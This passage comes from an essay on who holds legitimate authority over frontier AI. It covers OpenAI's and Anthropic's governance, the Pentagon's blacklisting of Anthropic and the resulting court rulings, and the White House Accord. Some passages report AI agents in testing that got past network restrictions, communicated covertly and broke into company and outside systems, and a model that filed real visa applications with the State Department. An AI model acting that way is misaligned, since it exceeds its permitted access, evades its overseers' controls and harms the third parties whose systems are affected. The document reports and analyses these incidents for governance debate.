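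The attorneys general attached conditions. The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the non-profit can halt the release of a model, and its chairman may not sit on the company's board. The attorneys general also get advance notice of important changes.

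These are real improvements, and two elected officials obtained them. But the officials' authority came from charity law. They could hold OpenAI to the purpose it had chosen, but their job didn't include asking whether Californians, let alone Kenyans, accept the risk. The two boards also share most of their members, so the non-profit's directors are largely supervising themselves.

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its charitable mission. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Musk also owned a rival AI company, so he was a poor representative of the public. Members of the public generally can't sue over a charity's mission themselves.

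### Anthropic's trustees and its pledge to pause

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its most unusual feature is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The idea is that people with nothing to gain from sales should choose the people who supervise management.

Anthropic's trust answers the question of interest fairly well. The question of authorisation is harder, because Anthropic chose the first trustees and the trustees choose their own successors. Like the guardians Dahl described, they are a small group who hold power because of their judgement and public spirit, and nobody outside the group can remove them. But they are weaker than Dahl's guardians, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. They also act slowly, because their main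 power is to replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive. By then, a dangerous model might have been on sale for months.

Anthropic's written promises have proved easy to change. In 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped this pledge in a new version in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

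A decent argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops by itself, the less careful ones will set the pace. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023. It was able to withdraw the pledge without a regulator's agreement, and anyone who had relied on the pledge could do nothing. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He may well mean it, but the people who would have to come to that belief have spent years and many billions of dollars acting on the opposite belief. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic's agreements for computing power in the eleven months to August 2026 could be worth up to $517 billion.

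### Choosing who gets a model that can hack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The company said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals could have used it to break into many widely used systems, so Anthropic didn't make it generally available.

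Anthropic instead gave the model to a group of partners that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were supposed to find and fix the flaws before anyone else got a similar model. Anthropic chose the recipients, broadly by how much of the world depends on their software. Its announcement described no way to appeal its choices to anyone outside the company.

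Anthropic was free to keep the model off the market, but deciding who should get it first is more like governing. While the restriction lasted, the recipients could use the model to defend themselves, but a hospital in Brazil that wrote its own software could not. When a vaccine is scarce, health authorities, not the manufacturer, normally decide which patients get the first doses, and people can complain to those authorities.

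The list was sensible. Fixing Windows protects far more people than fixing one hospital's records, and the Linux Foundation looks after software that anyone may use for free. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also investors in Anthropic and customers it had reason to please. They might have been on any reasonable list, but an outsider would find that easier to believe if someone without a stake had chosen them.

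OpenAI faced the same decision in September with GPT-6 Astra, which it called its first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking on its scale. Axios reported that a small group of testers would get access to the model's full hacking ability. OpenAI released a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI itself wrote the scale, rated the model and chose the testers.

Without waiting for a law, both companies could publish their criteria, give reasons to those they refuse, and let an independent reviewer overturn a refusal. This would improve their procedural legitimacy, but the companies would still lack proper authority, just as Facebook's Oversight Board does.

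### Pausing, resuming and calling for a slowdown

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past network restrictions, communicated with each other when they were meant to be separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

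OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. According to Axios, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. The Associated Press reported that, after further incidents, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September and said it would resume once it was confident it had enough additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended its riskier training for several weeks, along with hacking tests by outsiders.

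Like the biologists in 1974, the companies deserve some credit for stopping, but they also left it to themselves to decide when to start again.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI was starting to do much of the work of building the next AI, which might outpace anyone's ability to control it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the ones at OpenAI could take over the entire internet. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

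Altman agreed and promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also approved, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he notes that Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to sell its shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious reason to suggest that everyone slow down. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He offers this as a reason for companies to accept his plan, but it might give a smaller competitor a reason to reject it.

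An agreement among the largest firms in an industry to limit how fast they improve their products would look much like a cartel, even if they had excellent reasons for it. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. That seems right, and the support should go beyond immunity from competition law. Companies that set a limit among themselves can also agree to raise it, and they will be under the most pressure to do so when it begins to cost them money.

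By November Amodei had moved further towards public control. He outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, accept tests and audits, admit evaluators, obey limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and keep to a controlled pace overall. Under such a law, Anthropic's proposals would bind the company only if a legislature agreed with them. Anthropic's interest in the outcome would still justify checking the details, but it would no longer cast doubt on who was making the decision.

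### Evaluators inside the company

In October Anthropic gave company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk staff to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The evaluators can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove a few narrow kinds of information, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

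Most outsiders get much less access than this. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could say. METR had asked developers to let evaluators interview staff privately, publish assessments promptly and disclose the limits on their access.

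Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison fits the access METR gets but not its power, because a bank doesn't choose its examiner, and the examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change what it does. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably decline to invite it again. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. They note that banking supervision also began with agreement among the banks and became binding only later, so a voluntary start isn't a reason to dismiss the scheme.

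METR would be most useful if its reports led others to act. A legislature or a court could make good use of a credible public statement that a company had broken its own safety rules. For this to work, evaluators must be free to anger the companies, so the companies shouldn't be able to replace them. The voluntary accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and others signed at the White House in September calls for outside auditors across the industry.

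### "Who elected you?"

In a *60 Minutes* interview that CBS broadcast in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making decisions about AI. When Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He said this was one reason he had always wanted regulation.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". The newsletter Obsolete objects to the word "how", arguing that a democratic process for something this important would begin by asking whether to build it at all, and that Amodei has already answered that question for everybody. It compares him to an entrepreneur who builds the first nuclear weapon and is then merely open to governments having a say in its use. Congress ruled out private development of nuclear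 weapons in 1946 by putting the whole industry into public ownership.

The companies' public consultations so far support this objection. Anthropic once recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for Claude and vote on them. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) cite interviews with people who work on AI, who described public consultations as quick and narrow and said they gave the public little say over which problems to work on. The company chooses the questions and decides whether to follow the answers. Cohen and Suzor would give the public more ways to challenge a company from outside. This requires groups that can organise, a separation of powers, and information that the company doesn't control.

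Amodei might reply that he has offered more than consultation. When CBS asked him in September 2026 whether he would give the technology up to the government, he said he wouldn't trust any single government with it, but suggested "some kind of joint governance" by several elected ones, which he thought might take years. He has written that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" could arrive in 2027. If both estimates are right, joint governance will come too late for the decision it is meant for.

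### Two replies: markets and existing governments

The conservative website Townhall (2026) mistook the 2025 interview for a new one when a clip of it circulated a year later. It questions whether innovation should be put to a vote, arguing that fearful voters would block most progress and that the market already holds Amodei and Altman to account by punishing bad risks and rewarding useful products. Hundreds of thousands of businesses pay to use Claude, so in a sense people choose AI every day.

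Part of this is clearly right. The bicycle and the spreadsheet were adopted without a referendum, and a country that required one for every invention would be poor. But a market reflects only the preferences of people who buy and sell. Someone whose water company gets hacked isn't a customer of the firm that made the hacking tool, and can't punish it by shopping elsewhere. Customers also can't punish a firm for a catastrophe before it happens, and the worst catastrophes may leave no firm or customers behind. According to the article, democracy belongs where people decide "who holds power and how far that power reaches", which is what Amodei's critics are asking about.

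The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives a better reply in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, which opposes having more people take part directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that much of what AI does raises no special demand for legitimation, and that new forums would duplicate existing legislatures, courts and agencies. Participation also takes time and money, so the people with the most to spare would have the most influence. Participants may overlook moral problems that matter to people who aren't taking part. He thinks more participation is the wrong kind of remedy for injustice, and would prefer to make existing government institutions more democratic.

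Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue for participation because listening to people is part of treating them as equals, even when it doesn't lead to better decisions. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People didn't think the algorithm was fairer when its workings were explained, but they did when they could discuss and change the result. Even so, 80% of the groups changed nothing, much as Cambridge's review board kept nearly all of the NIH's rules. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that people may instead have trusted the result because they had seen for themselves that they couldn't improve on it. Either way, the experiment measured how fair people thought the process was, which is evidence of perceived legitimacy.

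Himmelreich seems right about consultations that companies run. A thousand people chosen by Anthropic have no more authority over the rest of us than Anthropic does. But by his argument the companies have no authority either, so the question goes back to governments. A legislature can decide whether a company may build something, as well as how.

The companies could answer that governments have already decided to let them proceed, since everyone in Congress has heard of ChatGPT and people in a free country may do what the law doesn't forbid. This is a serious argument for ordinary products, where silence normally means that nobody minds. It is weaker here because the companies have told Congress that the danger is grave and the law inadequate. Even a clear vote in Congress would represent only Americans.

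### Do safety advocates seek power?

Several of the leading AI companies began with people worried about AI. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo argues that this is part of a pattern. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time but wrote only for himself, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking". He means that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, such as raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, shaping the values of AI models and keeping research secret.

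Ngo thinks that people who care mainly about results, believe that time is short and expect nobody else to act will naturally try to get control. He doesn't accuse them of bad faith, but outsiders can't see their motives. To outsiders, someone who wants power to save the world looks much like someone who just wants power, so they resist both. His examples of this resistance are campaigns against billionaire funding and against companies that keep their models private.

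Safety advocates can fairly answer that every campaign raises money and lobbies governments, and that a group which refused to would lose. Ngo accepts that getting anything done requires seeking some power, and that AI companies seek a great deal of it too. He claims only that safety advocates seek power more than most advocacy groups do, and he supports this with plausible reasons but no measurements. A later commenter on the essay accepts Ngo's facts but thinks his advice has turned out to be of little use, because American politics divides people over any issue that becomes prominent enough, however cooperatively its advocates behave.

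That may be true of backlash, which depends mostly on perceived legitimacy. The right to rule is a better basis for Ngo's advice. He warns against believing that it is your job to ensure that things go well, because other people then become obstacles to your plan, and you will try to control them. He thinks that only the US president, if anyone, is in a position to think that way, and that everyone else should try to make contributions that will help if the rest of the world cooperates. He also expects more people to take AI seriously as its effects become obvious, so he cares less about whether the people in charge are worried about AI today than about whether they are competent enough to respond sensibly when they have to.

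## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes. The government then did much more than stop buying from Anthropic, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether it was entitled to do so.

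### Two limits in a contract

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

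The Pentagon used Claude on looser terms than the public gets. For example, it could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and hack into other countries' systems. But the terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person's approval.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January Hegseth ordered his officials to put similar wording into every AI contract.

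Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He didn't think Claude was reliable enough to fire weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

Manufacturers often give reasons like the first. A company that says its tyres are unsafe above a certain speed isn't claiming to run the roads, and it probably knows more about its tyres than the driver does. The second reason is mostly political. Anthropic was worried partly because Claude might be very good at watching people, but it can't work out from its knowledge of Claude how much privacy Americans should give up for security. It can refuse to help without knowing this, but it would need some further authority to settle the matter for everyone.

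Relations got worse after an Anthropic executive spoke to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about Claude's part in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) cites media reports, which Anthropic gave the court, identifying the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Pentagon officials thought the executive was questioning their use of Claude. Amodei told them Anthropic had no objection, but they had begun to wonder whether they could rely on the company.

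Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. So he was threatening either to exclude Claude as a security risk or to compel its supply because the military needed it. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

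### From a refusal to a blacklist

On 27 February President Trump called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant that a company that made boots for the army could no longer use Claude, even for its civilian business.

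On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let the Pentagon keep untrustworthy suppliers out of its computer systems. Lawfare identified only one earlier use of these powers, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, and no earlier designation of an American company.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. He also thought the risk had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

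Pentagon regulations made the under secretary for intelligence responsible for assessing the risk. Michael said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI. Even if it had, he was a poor choice, because he was judging whether a company threatened national security while trying to get it to sign a contract. Two days after the date on his memo, he emailed Amodei a new draft of that contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

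Anthropic sued on 9 March. Challenges under one of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic brought its other claims in Judge Lin's court in California.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The designation before her rested on Section 3252, an older military procurement law. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a sensitive military system, maliciously add something to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. She held that Congress meant the law to cover hidden attacks, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly refusing a contract term.

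By then the government had given up its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after the Pentagon installed it. Anthropic can't see how anyone is using an installed version, change it or switch it off. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before they install it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin answered that many other software suppliers could attempt the same thing, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

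She concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years without calling them a security risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after newspapers had reported the dispute, and he and Trump acted the day after Amodei's public statement. The government also kept dealing with Anthropic despite treating it as a potential saboteur. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, and news reports said the National Security Agency had started using it.

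Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to answer the accusations before the government acted on them. The government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic.

Lin didn't order the Pentagon to buy anything, and wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Courts give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer, because it has to get its own work done. Lin thought that latitude didn't apply here, because the government had acted as a sovereign rather than a customer when it barred Anthropic from all federal work, told other firms to shun it and made a public example of it.

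### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington had been less sympathetic from the start. In April they refused to suspend the other designation while they reviewed it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

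On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The 2018 Act is broader than Section 3252. It covers "any person", not just an adversary, and its list of dangers ends with "or otherwise manipulate", where the older law has "subvert".

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas reasoned that this manipulates how the product works, even if the company does it with "noble intentions". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on the majority's reading, the Act covers what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of motive. This reading is sensible because if a "critical defense system" using Claude were to "fail to engage", as Katsas worried it might, the people it was supposed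 to protect could die whatever the programmers had intended.

The two courts also understood the facts differently. Katsas noted that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. Lin had found that, in an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She described the Pentagon's two limits as written promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas thought the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

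These accounts can be reconciled, because Anthropic can't access a model that the Pentagon has already installed but does train the next one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority relied on this power over training and updates after the government had dropped its claim about installed models. Testing would catch a new model that always refused to fire, though it might miss one that refused only in rare circumstances. But that risk is a reason to be careful about putting any AI model into a weapon, including one from a company that accepts every lawful use.

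The majority's reading of "manipulate" also seems too broad. Suppose a company sells lorries with a device that limits them to 90 km/h, and says so in the brochure. An army would be sensible not to drive them into battle, but it would be odd to declare the manufacturer a risk to national security. Yet the majority's reading seems to cover this case, because the company deliberately limited what the lorries can do.

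Judge Karen Henderson dissented for roughly this reason. She thought Congress was worried about things like sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. At the hearing in May, she had told the lawyers, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Under the majority's ruling, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise argues that the government could now use the Act against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

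The majority rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims too. It held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and then given it a fair chance to object. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company wanted more regulation of AI.

This last point has some merit. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon had still given it a clearance and a contract. Anthropic's refusal to sign could well explain why the Pentagon no longer wanted Claude in its systems. The refusal doesn't explain why a maker of army boots should also have to give up Claude, or why Michael complained about the press in his memo. On those matters Lin's argument seems stronger.

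Anthropic's loss in Washington stands despite its win in California, because the two designations rest on different laws. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's business, including its work for most other agencies. MeriTalk described a similar division in April, after the courts' temporary rulings.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear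 the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Should a supplier have a say in a war?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. In the brief, which it summarised in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the President and the American people. It added that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a danger even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

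This is a strong argument. A warship contains parts from hundreds of companies. If each could forbid lawful operations it disapproved of, the navy could do only what all of them allowed, and captains would need legal advice during operations. Voters can't remove the suppliers, and the suppliers haven't seen the intelligence behind an order. Amodei himself accepts that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

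He says the exceptions he wanted "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The distinction is sensible, because a commander who knows months ahead that Claude won't run an autonomous weapon can use something else. But Michael told the California court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Anthropic was offering to be flexible, but if Michael's account is right, the offer was worse than a flat prohibition, because a general would have had to call a company during an attack to ask for permission.

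Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control over operations beyond its two limits. Anthropic told the Pentagon only that it couldn't build autonomous weapons with Claude, not that it couldn't have them. Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military's work to another company. The military may have lost a good tool because of the refusal, but the refusal didn't determine what the military could do.

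This defence depends on the military having other suppliers. If Anthropic were the only company able to make such a model, or if all the leading companies agreed to refuse the same uses, a refusal would come close to setting American military policy. People who would welcome an agreement on Anthropic's two limits might object if the companies agreed on different ones. An industry-wide rule about what the armed forces may do needs to come from a legislature.

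The phrase "all lawful uses" leaves such matters to the voters only if their elected representatives have considered them. Amodei complained that, on surveillance, they hadn't. Government lawyers are usually the first to decide what an old law allows a new technology to do, and in intelligence work they often decide in secret. Duffy, who writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the designation "legally dubious" and notes that Congress has been largely absent (Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*).

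In 1946 Congress decided whether soldiers or civilians would control the atomic bomb. It could also decide when a machine may kill without a person's approval, and how much the government may learn about Americans by using AI to combine their records. "All lawful uses" would no longer include these uses if Congress banned them. If Congress clearly allowed them, Anthropic could still refuse to take part but could no longer say that the law had failed to keep up with AI.

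Anthropic's surveillance limit protected only Americans, since its terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. The people most likely to face an American autonomous weapon live in other countries, and Congress is no more accountable to them than Hegseth or Amodei is.

### Refusing, choosing and punishing

The dispute was about three powers that are easy to confuse: a company's power to refuse a sale, the government's power to choose its suppliers, and the government's power to penalise a company in ways unrelated to the contract.

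Anthropic doesn't need anybody's mandate to refuse a sale, even if its leaders are wrong about autonomous weapons. A legislature can limit this freedom in an emergency. If the government really couldn't manage without Claude, it should have openly invoked a law such as the Defense Production Act and let a court decide whether the law gave it that power. That would at least have been consistent with what Hegseth said about Claude's value.

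The Pentagon is equally entitled to choose another supplier. It can reject Anthropic's terms as too awkward without proving that they are unreasonable. It can also tell a company that builds missiles for it not to put Claude in them, for the same reason that it can specify the steel. Voters gave authority over the armed forces to the President, not to Amodei.

But this authority doesn't include a right to ruin a company for embarrassing the government. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cost it several billion dollars in 2026. A government can have proper authority over an army and still use its power in a way that lacks procedural legitimacy. Most of what Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February fails Lazar's standard that the powerful should use the smallest range of power their purpose requires. If the purpose was to stop depending on Claude, the Pentagon could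 have replaced it and let the contract end. Both laws required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Lin found that he had merely repeated the wording of Section 3252, with no sign that anyone had considered an alternative.

The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld is harder to classify. Most of its legal effect is a choice of supplier, since it keeps Claude out of work done for the Pentagon, but calling Anthropic a risk to national security is closer to a penalty. More than a hundred of the company's business customers contacted it in alarm afterward, though most of them presumably had no military use for Claude. Congress could separate the choice of supplier from the penalty by letting an agency exclude a product because its restrictions don't suit the agency's needs, without judging whether its maker can be trusted.

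The Pentagon has its own reason to want this. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers. A company that has seen what happened to Anthropic may accept "all lawful uses" and keep quiet about what its model does badly. The army would then have to discover these weaknesses itself, perhaps during a battle.

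## Who writes public rules for AI in the United States and the European Union

Congress could have settled the questions that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over, but it left them to the two sides and the courts. Meanwhile, executives at a White House lunch, state legislators, officials in Brussels and engineers on private committees have been writing public rules for AI. These rules differ greatly in who backs them.

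| Rule | Who drafted it | Who approved it | Who enforces it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Mark Zuckerberg, with help from others | Donald Trump and six companies | Nobody | Any company that signed |
| State laws | Legislators, often with outside groups | The legislature and governor | State officials | The legislature, the courts or Congress |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The European Parliament and the Council | The Commission and national authorities | Parliament and the Council |
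| EU code of practice | Thirteen outside experts | The Commission and a board of member states | The Commission, through the Act | The Commission, or a company that withdraws |
| EU technical standards | Private committees | Private standards bodies, then the Commission | National authorities, through the Act | The standards bodies or the Commission |

### A one-page accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, talked about AI with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, when they sat together at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft to other executives. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered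 support for it, and he and some officials reportedly helped to shape the text.

The Accord fits on a page and asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
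4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Unlike a constitution, which also binds people who don't want to obey it, the Accord binds only its signatories, for as long as they choose, and has no penalties. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder came to the lunch but didn't sign, and they don't have to explain why.

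The companies also control the details. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no auditor and prescribes no method of testing, and that the signatories will meet regularly to set standards themselves. Each company can therefore choose and pay the firm that judges it. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" It's a good question, even though she runs a company that sells such assessments and would presumably benefit from stricter rules about who may carry them out.

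The Accord may have some indirect legal effect. Federal law already forbids companies to deceive their customers, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that advertised outside audits it never had. But the FTC's authority to punish the deception would come from Congress, and a company could avoid this risk by not promising audits.

The four layers themselves are hard to object to, and most would belong in a sensible law. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". The President was entitled to welcome the industry's promise, but his signature makes it look like a public rule without making it law. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the text says only that it may make sense to turn the promise into law "over time". President Biden obtained similar voluntary promises from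 AI companies in 2023, when the models were much weaker.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to Hindustan Times, the three vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are members. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, take part from outside.

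Journalists obtained a copy of the group's charter and made its contents public. The charter gives the Force 120 days, until February 2027, to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force may also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches. Wiles can extend the Force's term or hand its work to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*.

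Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the plan lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. Several influential Republican senators hadn't heard about the plan beforehand, according to UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said that nobody knew what authority the role would carry (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

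Trahan's objection is weak if the Force only gives advice. A President doesn't need a new law to ask his officials for a report, and the officials keep whatever powers Congress has already given their agencies. The objection is much stronger if the Force starts giving orders, because neither Trump nor Clayton can create a legal duty for a private company just by announcing one.

The Force came close to doing so in its first week. A model that Anthropic was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it found the real form online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department between May and August. After Anthropic disclosed this, the Force declared that developers must immediately disclose such incidents and repair any harm, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. But the charter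 treats a legal duty to report as something still to be considered. The declaration was therefore mostly a warning, although the government could still sue under existing laws.

The Force held its first formal meeting in mid-October. It adopted the charter and asked the President's science advisers to study the risks in three areas, including biosecurity and the control of models (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). It also put Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. Companies may hesitate to report embarrassing failures to him because he called Anthropic a security risk while he was negotiating a contract with it.

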